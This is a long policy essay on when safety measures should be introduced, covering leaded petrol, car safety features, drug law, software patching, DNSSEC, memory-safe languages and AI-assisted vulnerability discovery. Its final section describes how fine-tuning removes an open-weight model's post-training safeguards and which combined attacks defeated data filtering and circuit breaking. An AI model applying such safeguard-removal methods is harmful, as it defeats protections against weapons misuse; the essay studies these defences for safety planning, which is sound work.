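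Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, found that blood lead fell as lead came out of petrol in every country they examined. In the United States the average dropped by more than 90 per cent between 1976 and 1995. They did not screen the studies for quality, and some of the falls had other causes. In Christchurch, New Zealand, for example, blood lead dropped between 1978 and 1984 while the lead in petrol stayed the same. Removing lead from petrol is still the best explanation for much of the decline, because blood lead and lead in petrol fell at nearly the same time in so many places.

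Countries that phased out leaded petrol later also benefited quickly. Shanghai began removing it in 1997. According to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*, the share of children there with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8 per cent that year to 25.7 per cent the next. Algeria, the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, did so in 2021, about 99 years after the fuel's launch, and the change still protected children who had not yet been born.

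Regulating leaded petrol could do little for people whom lead had already harmed, since most of the damage to a child's brain is permanent. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points, or roughly 2.6 points per person.

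Lead in soil is a smaller but continuing source. If New Orleans soil keeps losing lead at the rate in the table, the level will halve about every 17 years. Wind and traffic lift soil dust back into the air. In London, lead in air samples from 2014 to 2018 matched the lead in road dust and topsoil, long after Britain had banned leaded petrol. *Urban Airborne Lead* traces most of the airborne lead in El Paso, Texas, to contaminated soil. The hair study also fits a fast fall followed by a slow decline, although it used only 47 samples and local smelters closed during the same period.

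Cleaning up playgrounds and old houses is less urgent than cutting the source of contamination, because a later cleanup can still protect the children who will use them afterwards.

### Cars: features that existed long before anyone required them

With cars, manufacturers were selling the safety features years before regulators required them.

| Feature | Invented | First offered | Required in all new US cars |
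|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point seat belt | 1958 | 1959, by Volvo | 1968 models, as lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats |
| Airbag | 1952 | 1973, by General Motors | 1998 models |
| Electronic stability control | Late 1980s | 1995, by Mercedes-Benz | 2012 models |

Regulators required seat belts about 9 years after they first went on sale, airbags after 25 years and electronic stability control after 17. Stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid.

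A requirement for new cars then takes full effect only once the old ones have left the road. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and own more than 250 million, so each year's new vehicles make up about 6 per cent of the total, close to the replacement rate in the sales-rule example earlier. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, estimates that a new safety feature typically takes about three decades from its first appearance to reach 95 per cent of registered vehicles.

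Requiring a feature earlier helps most when many manufacturers are still leaving it out. At 16 million new vehicles a year, if half already have the feature, requiring it five years sooner puts it on 40 million more vehicles (16 million × ½ × 5). If nine-tenths already have it, the gain is 8 million.

In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, estimated that these technologies had saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The estimated number of lives saved per year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. An earlier study by the agency had estimated the total up to 2002 at 328,551, so nearly half of the lives saved came in the last ten years of the period.

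The estimate comes from a model of how many people would have died in the same crashes without the equipment. It includes lives saved by features that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, so only part of the total is due to regulation.

### Belts that nobody wore

Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved, but for years they saved far fewer than they could have. In 1984, 16 years after belts became compulsory equipment, only about 14 per cent of American drivers wore them. New York's law requiring people to wear belts took effect that December, and other states followed. By 2012, use had risen to 86 per cent. In Britain, new cars had to have front belts from 1967, but only about 40 per cent of people wore them until a law made it compulsory in January 1983. Use rose to more than 90 per cent almost at once.

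Most cars already had belts by the time these laws arrived, so the laws could protect people without anyone replacing a vehicle. If 80 per cent of cars have belts and 14 per cent of the people in those cars wear them, about 11 per cent of all occupants are protected. Raising use to 50 per cent would protect 40 per cent of occupants, whereas fitting belts in every remaining car would protect only 14 per cent. Once most people have a safeguard, getting them to use it can protect far more people than installing more.

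American legislators might not have been able to pass such laws in 1968. When regulators required that 1974 models not start until the people in front had fastened their belts, drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed the requirement within the year. Early airbags inflated with so much force that they killed nearly 300 people, many of them children, before manufacturers redesigned them. Requiring airbags earlier would have saved more lives overall, but it would also have put more of the dangerous early design on the road.

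### Why laws so often follow disasters

Before a disaster, the firms that a rule would burden know what they stand to lose, but the people it would save don't know that it would save them. Afterwards the victims can be identified, and politicians face political consequences for doing nothing. Researchers at Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, call such shocks "focusing events" and stress that the chance for reform passes as attention moves on.

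Thalidomide, the standard example, is a sedative that a German company began selling in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe damage, often shortened or missing limbs. The company withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. Americans largely escaped the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety.

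Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961. By the summer of 1962, opponents had weakened it badly. The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July, and President Kennedy signed a strengthened version of the bill 87 days later, on 10 October.

The law's most important new requirement was that companies prove their drugs work. This had little to do with thalidomide, which Kelsey had blocked under an existing safety rule. Congress had passed that rule in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. The thalidomide disaster won the new law enough votes to pass in 1962, but reformers had been working on much of its content for years. The law also required the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs approved since 1938, so it covered products already on sale.

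British asbestos rules followed a similar course. In 1979 an official inquiry recommended lower dust limits and licences for removal contractors. The government did not carry out these recommendations until after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months.

A draft law prepared before a disaster can therefore be worth more than the drafting time it saves. Suppose public attention lasts 12 months after a disaster, drafting a law takes 18 months and passing it takes 6. Campaigners with a finished draft get their law after 6 months. Those who start drafting on the day of the disaster finish 6 months after attention has faded, and may get no law at all.

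Institutions also have to exist beforehand. Chatham House credits the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis partly to the regulators and legal frameworks already in place. It contrasts those reforms with the response to the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions but led to few lasting international mechanisms.

Waiting for a disaster before regulating is a bad plan when the harm is scattered or slow, and a worse one when the first disaster would be irreversible. Asbestos victims died one at a time, decades after exposure, so no single event revealed the scale of the harm to the public.

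### The case against acting on every early warning

Some warnings are wrong, and acting on them can do harm, although these histories seem to favour restricting products at the first serious warning. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated. No epidemic followed, and officials stopped the programme after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths.

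Restrictions can also deprive people of useful things. One writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. He probably overstated the law's effect, since the number of new drugs was already falling before it passed and fell in other countries too. But waiting longer for a good drug does harm patients.

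Restricting a product early is worthwhile if the chance that it is harmful exceeds the break-even probability, which is the cost of the restriction divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 had cost 4 billion guilders in more expensive substitutes and saved 41 billion if asbestos was seriously harmful. The ban was worthwhile if the chance of serious harm exceeded about 10 per cent, and by 1965 the chance was far higher than that. A ban may not be worthwhile when people have only a vague suspicion about a material. If governments banned 20 such materials at 4 billion guilders each and only one turned out to be as harmful as asbestos, the bans would cost 80 billion and save 41 billion.

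Cheaper measures are worthwhile at a lower probability of harm. If dust control had cost 0.4 billion and prevented half the harm, it would have been worthwhile at a probability of only 2 per cent. Deane's 1898 report could have justified dust control, even if not a ban.

Hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. In every case study in the European Environment Agency's 2001 report, governments had ignored a warning that proved right. The editors asked contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, but this cannot correct for how the editors chose the cases. The success stories discussed earlier have the same problem. For the second report, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors again sought out specialists who had already studied each hazard extensively.

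### The Agency's reply

In the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* tried to answer the charge that precaution leads to many false alarms. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

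| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. They add that the costs were mainly economic, that governments can quickly notice and reverse a mistaken rule, and that even mistaken rules encouraged useful research and new products.

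The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that an earlier version of the study used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the classification involves judgement, and publish the full list so that others can repeat it.

The review shows that critics often cite bad examples. Its list includes acid rain and the ozone layer, which were real problems. But the review is much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. Proving that something is harmless is hard, so a strict standard of proof will leave most doubtful cases in the "uncertain" group. If half of the 32 cases in that group were eventually shown to be harmless, and governments had restricted them, false alarms would rise from 4 to 20, or 23 per cent of the list. The list also omits precautionary rules that nobody complained about,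 so it cannot show what share of all such rules were mistaken.

Some alarms did harm without leading to regulation, so leaving them out also understates the harm. Some British parents stopped vaccinating their children after a small 1998 study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, although health authorities kept recommending it. Governments do not always correct mistakes quickly. The swine flu programme ended within a year, but the saccharin labels lasted from 1977 until 2000.

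Governments can sometimes divide an intervention into steps, taking some early and delaying others until there is more evidence. In March 1976, one member of the committee advising on swine flu suggested making the vaccine at once but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Manufacturing took months but did little harm if the alarm proved false, while the medical risk came from injecting millions of healthy people. The director of the Center for Disease Control rejected the idea because distribution would take too long. This objection was serious, since in the 1957 epidemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. But officials could have reduced this lead time by preparing clinics and delivery routes while the vaccine stayed in storage.

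## Security fixes: patches, protocol upgrades and safer programming languages

A software maker can send a finished fix to millions of computers within hours, so distribution should be much less of an obstacle than it was for swine flu vaccine. But many owners have to install the fix themselves, and often take about three months to do so. Other fixes work only when several organisations adopt them, and these can take decades to spread. Google, by contrast, took five years to cut one large class of flaws in its Android phone software by more than three-quarters. It did this by writing new parts in safer programming languages, starting about ten years after the first Android phones went on sale, and left most of the old code alone.

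| Fix | Who has to act | What a late start loses |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The maker, then each owner | Computers that attackers reach before the owner installs it |
| Protocol upgrade | Organisations at both ends of a connection | Years of protection, because adoption is slow whenever it starts |
| Safer language for new code | The maker | Protection from flaws already in the old code, which become fewer with age |

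### How quickly attacks follow a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner has not allowed, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. Software makers usually disclose a flaw and release its patch together. The time to exploit runs from disclosure to the first attack, and the time to patch runs from disclosure until an owner installs the patch. If an attack reaches a computer before its owner installs the patch, the patch is too late, however quickly the maker wrote it.

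*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers use before a patch is publicly available, and an n-day as one they first use afterwards. The time to exploit is negative for a zero-day.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the best-known averages. SecurityBuzz's *Cybercriminals Shave Exploitation Times to Record Lows* gives the figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the later ones.

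| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020–21 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack anywhere in the world. The latest average is negative, which Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes to mean that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists. That is true of many flaws, but patches can still help when the average is negative. Suppose attackers use six flaws 30 days before their patches come out and four flaws 20 days after. The mean is −10 days, yet owners had 20 days to patch the four flaws before anyone attacked them. Patches for the other six would still have protected everyone the attackers had not yet reached. Until recently that was usually most people because, as Charrier and colleagues note, only the best-resourced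 groups had zero-day attacks, and they kept them to themselves.

The averages are also imprecise. The 2023 figure comes from 138 flaws, and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that some of the dates are estimates, because victims often do not disclose when an attack began. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, a less reliable secondary account, adds that Mandiant left out 15 flaws that attackers took unusually long to use, and that including them would have raised the mean to 47 days. If so, part of the steep fall between 2022 and 2023 may come from leaving them out. The downward trend is still fairly clear, because n-days show it too. In 2023 attackers used 12 per cent of the n-days in the sample within a day, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month, and CPO Magazine reports that these shares were higher than in earlier years.

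*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 30 September 2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers used about 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. Subtracting the zero-days leaves the n-days, flaws that already had a patch, which rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. N-days therefore account for more than half of the growth, and faster patching could have stopped those attacks. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, so this pattern may not last.

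Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to study patches and work out what they fix. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Attacks can begin much sooner. WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, released an emergency patch on 17 July 2026, and attacks began about 90 minutes later (UT Austin RSOC, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, 2026).

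Even a quick patch can come too late if nobody has noticed the attacks. cPanel (2026), which makes software for managing websites, released a patch within 30 hours of confirming a serious flaw on 27 April. *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that a hosting company had seen attempts to use the flaw as early as 23 February, about 64 days before any patch. Noticing those first attempts might have saved two months, while writing the patch twice as fast would have saved at most 15 hours.

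### How long owners take to install a patch

In figures published in October 2026, the credit-rating company Moody's put the median time from disclosure to patching at 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years, so they predate most of this year's surge in disclosures.

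Owners therefore patched the dangerous flaws only 20 days sooner than the others. They could do much better by choosing what to patch first, because attackers use very few flaws. Google counted 141 flaws in use between January and August, while the US government had counted more than 67,000 new flaws in 2026 by late September, so the share in use was about 0.2 per cent. Some owners already work to much shorter deadlines. US federal agencies, for example, had until 3 May to deal with the cPanel flaw, five days after the patch came out.

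Published figures often measure periods with different start and end points, which makes them easy to misuse. Mandiant's 7 days and Moody's 87 cannot be added to show that a typical computer is exposed to attack for 94 days, because Mandiant's figure is a mean, ends at the first attack anywhere, and covers a different set of flaws. Rapid7 (2026) uses a third measure, the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A flaw joins that list only after an attack has happened and been discovered, so Rapid7's measure will usually give a longer time than Mandiant's for the same flaw.

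A simple model illustrates the harm from slow installation. Suppose attackers start on the day the patch comes out and each day break into 0.2 per cent of the servers still unpatched. If owners install the patch at a steady rate with a median of 87 days, the attackers eventually break into 20 per cent of the servers. With a median of 30 days, they break into 8 per cent. If the maker instead releases the patch a week late, with attacks already under way, the total rises only from 20 to 21 per cent. At these rates, helping owners install patches faster prevents far more break-ins than helping the maker finish a few days sooner.

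The earlier model of diffusion assumed that an update reached every unit on the day it took effect. This is roughly true of web browsers, which update themselves, but much less true of company servers, whose owners often want to test a patch before installing it. WordPress, which can install many security updates automatically, falls in between. Falcon Internet's *wp2shell* (2026) estimated that about one in five affected sites still lacked WordPress's July patch five weeks after its release. This is a hosting company's rough estimate, but at the pace Moody's found, about three-quarters of sites would still have been unpatched by then.

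### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In 2024 researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but nobody could see how to exploit them, so they went unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a team at the security firm Calif used AI in 2026 to show that attackers could exploit PHP after all. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had been in the code for more than a decade. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and months of private work followed.

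News of the flaws leaked before the patches were out, and there were unconfirmed reports that working attack code had leaked too. The PHP team scheduled an emergency release for 14:00 UTC on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice from that day on what to do before the patch was out. One PHP developer warned that only the patch would protect a site. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the release, so the time to exploit was −4 days by Mandiant's measure. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attacks began soon after the release.

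Some organisations took their sites down to gain time. Tsai quotes the security company Malwarebytes telling readers that websites in maintenance mode that day might be offline as a precaution. This can be sensible even if an attack is unlikely. If a day offline costs £10,000 and a break-in would cost £1 million, closing for the day is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is above 1 per cent. But this only works for short periods, because the same site would lose £870,000 if it stayed closed for Moody's median of 87 days.

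The patches covered four recent versions of PHP, but many servers run older ones. Their owners had to move to a newer version first, which can break a website that relies on old features. Years of postponed upgrades had left these owners dependent on old versions, so the fix took much more work than installing a patch.

The early damage looks small. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the flaws had threatened large parts of the internet but had not brought them down, and that mass hacks had largely been averted. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

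As with Y2K, the best test is what happened to the people who did little. If the attack had been easy to carry out at scale, servers running outdated versions of PHP should have suffered visibly, however quickly everyone else patched. The feared wave of hacks did not come in the first nine days after the release, which suggests that attackers found it harder than many people had expected. But nine days is too short to be confident, because Kutscher puts the median time before an organisation discovers an intruder at 14 days. The emergency response was still reasonable given what people knew on 21 October.

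The maintainers could have fixed the bugs more easily in 2024, as part of an ordinary release. Leaving them unfixed was defensible while only a rare expert could have turned them into an attack. As AI lowers the skill required, a bug that nobody can exploit today becomes more likely to be exploitable in a year or two, so maintainers should fix more of the bugs they aren't sure anyone could exploit.

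### Why it is getting harder to prepare in secret

Makers try to keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready. When many organisations have to prepare their own versions of a fix, all of them have to know about the flaw, and any of them could leak it. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any week. Ten organisations have a 67 per cent chance of keeping the secret for four weeks, but fifty have only 13 per cent.

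AI makes even a small leak about a security flaw more serious. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, who found that AI agents could work out how to exploit a flaw from a rough idea of it. Until recently, a software maker could announce a forthcoming patch so that administrators could prepare, without revealing much to attackers. Such an announcement may now give attackers enough to start working on an exploit before the patch is released. Madhavapeddy proposes that open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, develop fixes in private and release them continuously, without waiting for an agreed date.

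*PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) compares the PHP emergency with one in 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Moussouris expects many more joint efforts like these as people use AI to examine the software that everyone depends on. For the 2008 flaw, engineers had both a patch and a protocol upgrade.

### DNSSEC: a standard that needs both ends

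When someone types a website's name, a server called a resolver uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the site's numerical address. The original DNS design, from 1983, gave resolvers no reliable way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so a forger could send people to the wrong site.

Engineers published the first standard for signing DNS answers, known as DNSSEC, in 1997. It proved impractical at scale, and they replaced it in 2005. The top level of DNS was signed in July 2010, and the .com registry followed in March 2011, 14 years after the first standard and 28 years after DNS itself.

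Kaminsky showed in 2008 that forgery was far easier than most experts had thought. Software makers met in secret in March and released a patch together on 8 July. Kaminsky offered a test on his website, and the share of people whose resolver failed it dropped from 86 to 52 per cent in just over two weeks. The patch made forgery much harder but, unlike a signature, it could not rule forgery out. Any company that installed the patch protected its own users immediately, whatever other companies did.

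A signature protects a lookup only if the website's owner has signed the name and the user's resolver checks it. In measurements from 2024 and 2025, nearly 30 years after the first standard, resolvers that check signatures served about a third of the world's users, but owners had signed only about 4 per cent of .com names. If the two are independent, a random user looking up a random .com name has about a 1.3 per cent chance of protection.

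The benefit to each adopter depends on how many others have already adopted. When 5 per cent of users had resolvers that checked signatures, an owner who signed a name protected only 5 per cent of visitors, but spent as much money and effort as an owner does today. The adopter also bears the risk that a mistake with the signatures will make its website unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks them, as happened to the messaging company Slack in September 2021.

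If both sides adopt at the same pace, protection grows with the square of adoption. It is 1 per cent when each side has reached 10 per cent, and only 25 per cent when each has reached half. An estimate of the implementation time for a standard like this should therefore run until most of each side has adopted it. DNSSEC is still far from that point.

Checking DNSSEC signatures has spread further than signing because fewer people had to decide. The American internet provider Comcast had turned on checking for all its customers by early 2012, and Google did the same for its public resolver in 2013. Signing requires separate action for each of millions of names, often by owners who have never heard of DNSSEC. Financial incentives help. The Dutch registry began discounting signed names in 2012, and more than half of .nl names are now signed.

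DNSSEC also lost some of its value while people put off deploying it. Most websites now encrypt their connections, and a browser warns the user when a site cannot prove its identity, so a forged address does less harm than it did in 1997. Before starting a slow protocol upgrade, engineers should ask whether an easier fix would solve most of the problem. The post-quantum migration also needs changes at both ends of a connection, but it has no comparable substitute.

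### Writing new code in safer languages

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Programmers have to prevent these flaws themselves in the older languages C and C++, while Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of them automatically. Charrier and colleagues attribute roughly 35 per cent of the 90 zero-days of 2025 to memory-safety flaws.

Around 2019 Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code, and in 2021 it added support for Rust, which suits the low-level parts of the system. Memory-safety flaws made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35 per cent in 2022 and 24 per cent in 2024. Google reported in November 2025 that the share had fallen below 20 per cent for the first time. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 and fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because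 other flaws became more common.

Google did this without rewriting most of the old code, because flaws are most common in new code. Programmers find and fix them as the code ages. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. This implies that the number of flaws in a piece of code halves every 1.7 to 2.8 years.

Suppose programmers add 100 memory-safety flaws a year and the number of flaws in existing code halves every 2.5 years. The total will settle at about 360, the level at which flaws are discovered as fast as they are added.

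1. It writes all new code in a safe language and leaves the old code alone. Five years later, after two halvings, 90 flaws remain.
2. It rewrites half of the old code safely but goes on writing new code in the old language. The total drops to 180 at once, then climbs back to 315 within five years.

The first option is much better and probably cheaper, because the company was going to write the new code anyway. Android's fall of more than three-quarters in five years is slightly larger than this model predicts, even though Google changed languages gradually. Better testing and other protections probably account for some of the fall.

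A late rule that covers only new code achieves more than a late rule that covers only new car sales, because old code becomes less dangerous as people repair it. A planner who starts late should therefore check whether the existing stock is already getting safer. If it is, a measure that covers only new units can still work well.

Safer languages also took less work to use than many programmers had feared. Google reported in 2025 that its programmers had to undo changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and spent 25 per cent less time reviewing them. It had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release.

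This evidence comes from a rich company that tests its code heavily and controls the whole project. Flaws in neglected software do not halve every few years, because nobody is looking for them. Safer languages also do not prevent mistakes such as faulty password checks. These are common in the networking equipment that attackers increasingly favour, so safer languages would help less there than on phones. People whose phones no longer receive updates do not benefit from Google's new code until they buy another phone.

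### Early access for defenders

AI could weaken the case for leaving old code alone. Old code has grown safer partly because its remaining flaws are hard to find, but AI can help people find some of them, as it did with the PHP flaws. If defenders find them first, old code will become safer faster than before, but if attackers do, Google's estimates will be too optimistic.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). By October the project had verified at least 129,000, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The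 Hacker News, 2026).

Far fewer fixes have appeared in public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's ledger of its own findings. By November Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, or 0.6 per cent of the total. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

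These figures probably make the project look worse than it is. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and has been sceptical of Glasswing, and a ledger can miss fixes that nobody has reported. Many findings had also not yet reached anyone who could fix them. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which only 2,096 were with maintainers and awaiting a fix. Still, more reports will not help much if they are poor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

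Large companies with access to the model did much better with their own software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared them with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the extra disclosures. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, reported about half as many in these firms' code and more in other firms' code, so some of the benefit may have spread to those other firms.

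Mosk also found that the share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The share fell because the total number of disclosed flaws rose. For example, if attackers use 3 flaws out of 100 before the project and 3 out of 300 afterwards, the share falls by two-thirds. The study is good evidence that early access helped large firms find and fix more flaws safely, but it does not yet show that attackers had fewer to use.

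These figures also don't measure how many owners installed the fixes, and the timing makes it unlikely that most did so during the head start. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated four to seven months in cyber skills, so attackers could expect a comparable model between August and November 2026. Even if every fix had been ready on the day Glasswing began, at Moody's pace half of the affected computers would have been patched by early July, and nine-tenths only by late January 2027.

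Early access is therefore most useful for software that updates itself, where a fix found in month three can reach nearly everyone by month four. For other software, early access would be worth more if some of the money spent on finding flaws went to the people who check reports, write patches and get them installed. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever once developers routinely write with it, but warns of a dangerous period before then. The length of that period will depend largely on how quickly owners install fixes for their existing software.

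## Which AI safeguards must be in place before a model is released

A company that hosts its own AI model can fix it without waiting for users to install updates, but some safeguards work well only if the developer builds them in during training. Publishing the weights rules out most other safeguards.

| Stage | What the developer can still add | Main cost | What is no longer possible |
|---|---|---|---|
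| Choosing the data | Any safeguard, including removal of dangerous material | Filtering the data once | Nothing is ruled out yet |
| Pretraining | Safety data in the rest of the run | Writing the data | Removing what the model has already learned, without starting again |
| Post-training | Refusals and rules of behaviour | Extra examples in a stage that happens anyway | Making the model reliably ignorant of a subject |
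| Internal use | Monitoring, access limits, better security | Staff time and slower work | Reversing a theft or what the model has already done |
| Hosted release | Filters, account checks, behaviour updates, withdrawal | Often only days of work | Taking back answers already given |
| Open-weight release | A new version that users may ignore | Persuading users to switch | Monitoring, bans and recall |

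### Choosing the training data

Dangerous knowledge is easiest to keep out of a model before training starts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of these models, they filtered the training data to remove text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They then tested the models with questions on related but fairly harmless knowledge.

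The filter searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and let through those with fewer than two, about 92 per cent of the total. The strict version deleted the rest. The researchers used a gentler version only for the last part of training. It passed the flagged documents to a small language model that could tell dangerous text from ordinary biology, and deleted about half as many documents as the strict version. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, and did no better than guessing on one of the two main tests of dangerous knowledge.

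Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The more important result is that the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

That is still not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data. The harmless stand-in dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. Filtering therefore makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

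Filtering also failed in two ways. First, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. Second, filtering does not seem to suppress harmful tendencies such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for behaviour that a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training data.

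The small language model used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training did. The share of machine time was larger. The whole filtering run took about 2,900 chip-hours (80 chips for a day and a half), and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts training a model of this size at roughly 20,000. The share should shrink for larger models, because a filter reads each document once whatever the model's size, while training on that document takes more computation as the model grows.

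A developer who decides to filter the training data after pretraining has to pay for the whole run again. If a run costs £50 million and lasts three months, and filtering adds 1 per cent to the cost, then filtering costs £500,000 if it is done before the run. Doing it afterwards costs £50.5 million and delays the model by three months.

### When safety data has to go in

Developers can also add training text that teaches a model how to behave, and several experiments have tested different times for adding it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, added examples of refusals and, for some models, marked harmful text with a special tag. They introduced this material at the start, after 20 per cent of the run, after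 60 per cent, or never. Until then, each model saw only safe text.

The best starting point depended on how the finished model produced its answers. When models answered in the ordinary way, they were safest if the material was introduced 20 to 60 per cent of the way through the run, and those that never received it were the least safe before post-training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken safeguards even though it is harmless, the 20 per cent start did best. But when the tags were used to steer a model away from harmful continuations as it wrote, starting at the beginning was better. Starting early did not make the models less capable. Average scores on standard tests were 37.2 per cent for models that received the material from the beginning and 35.6 per cent for those that first received it 60 per cent of the way through.

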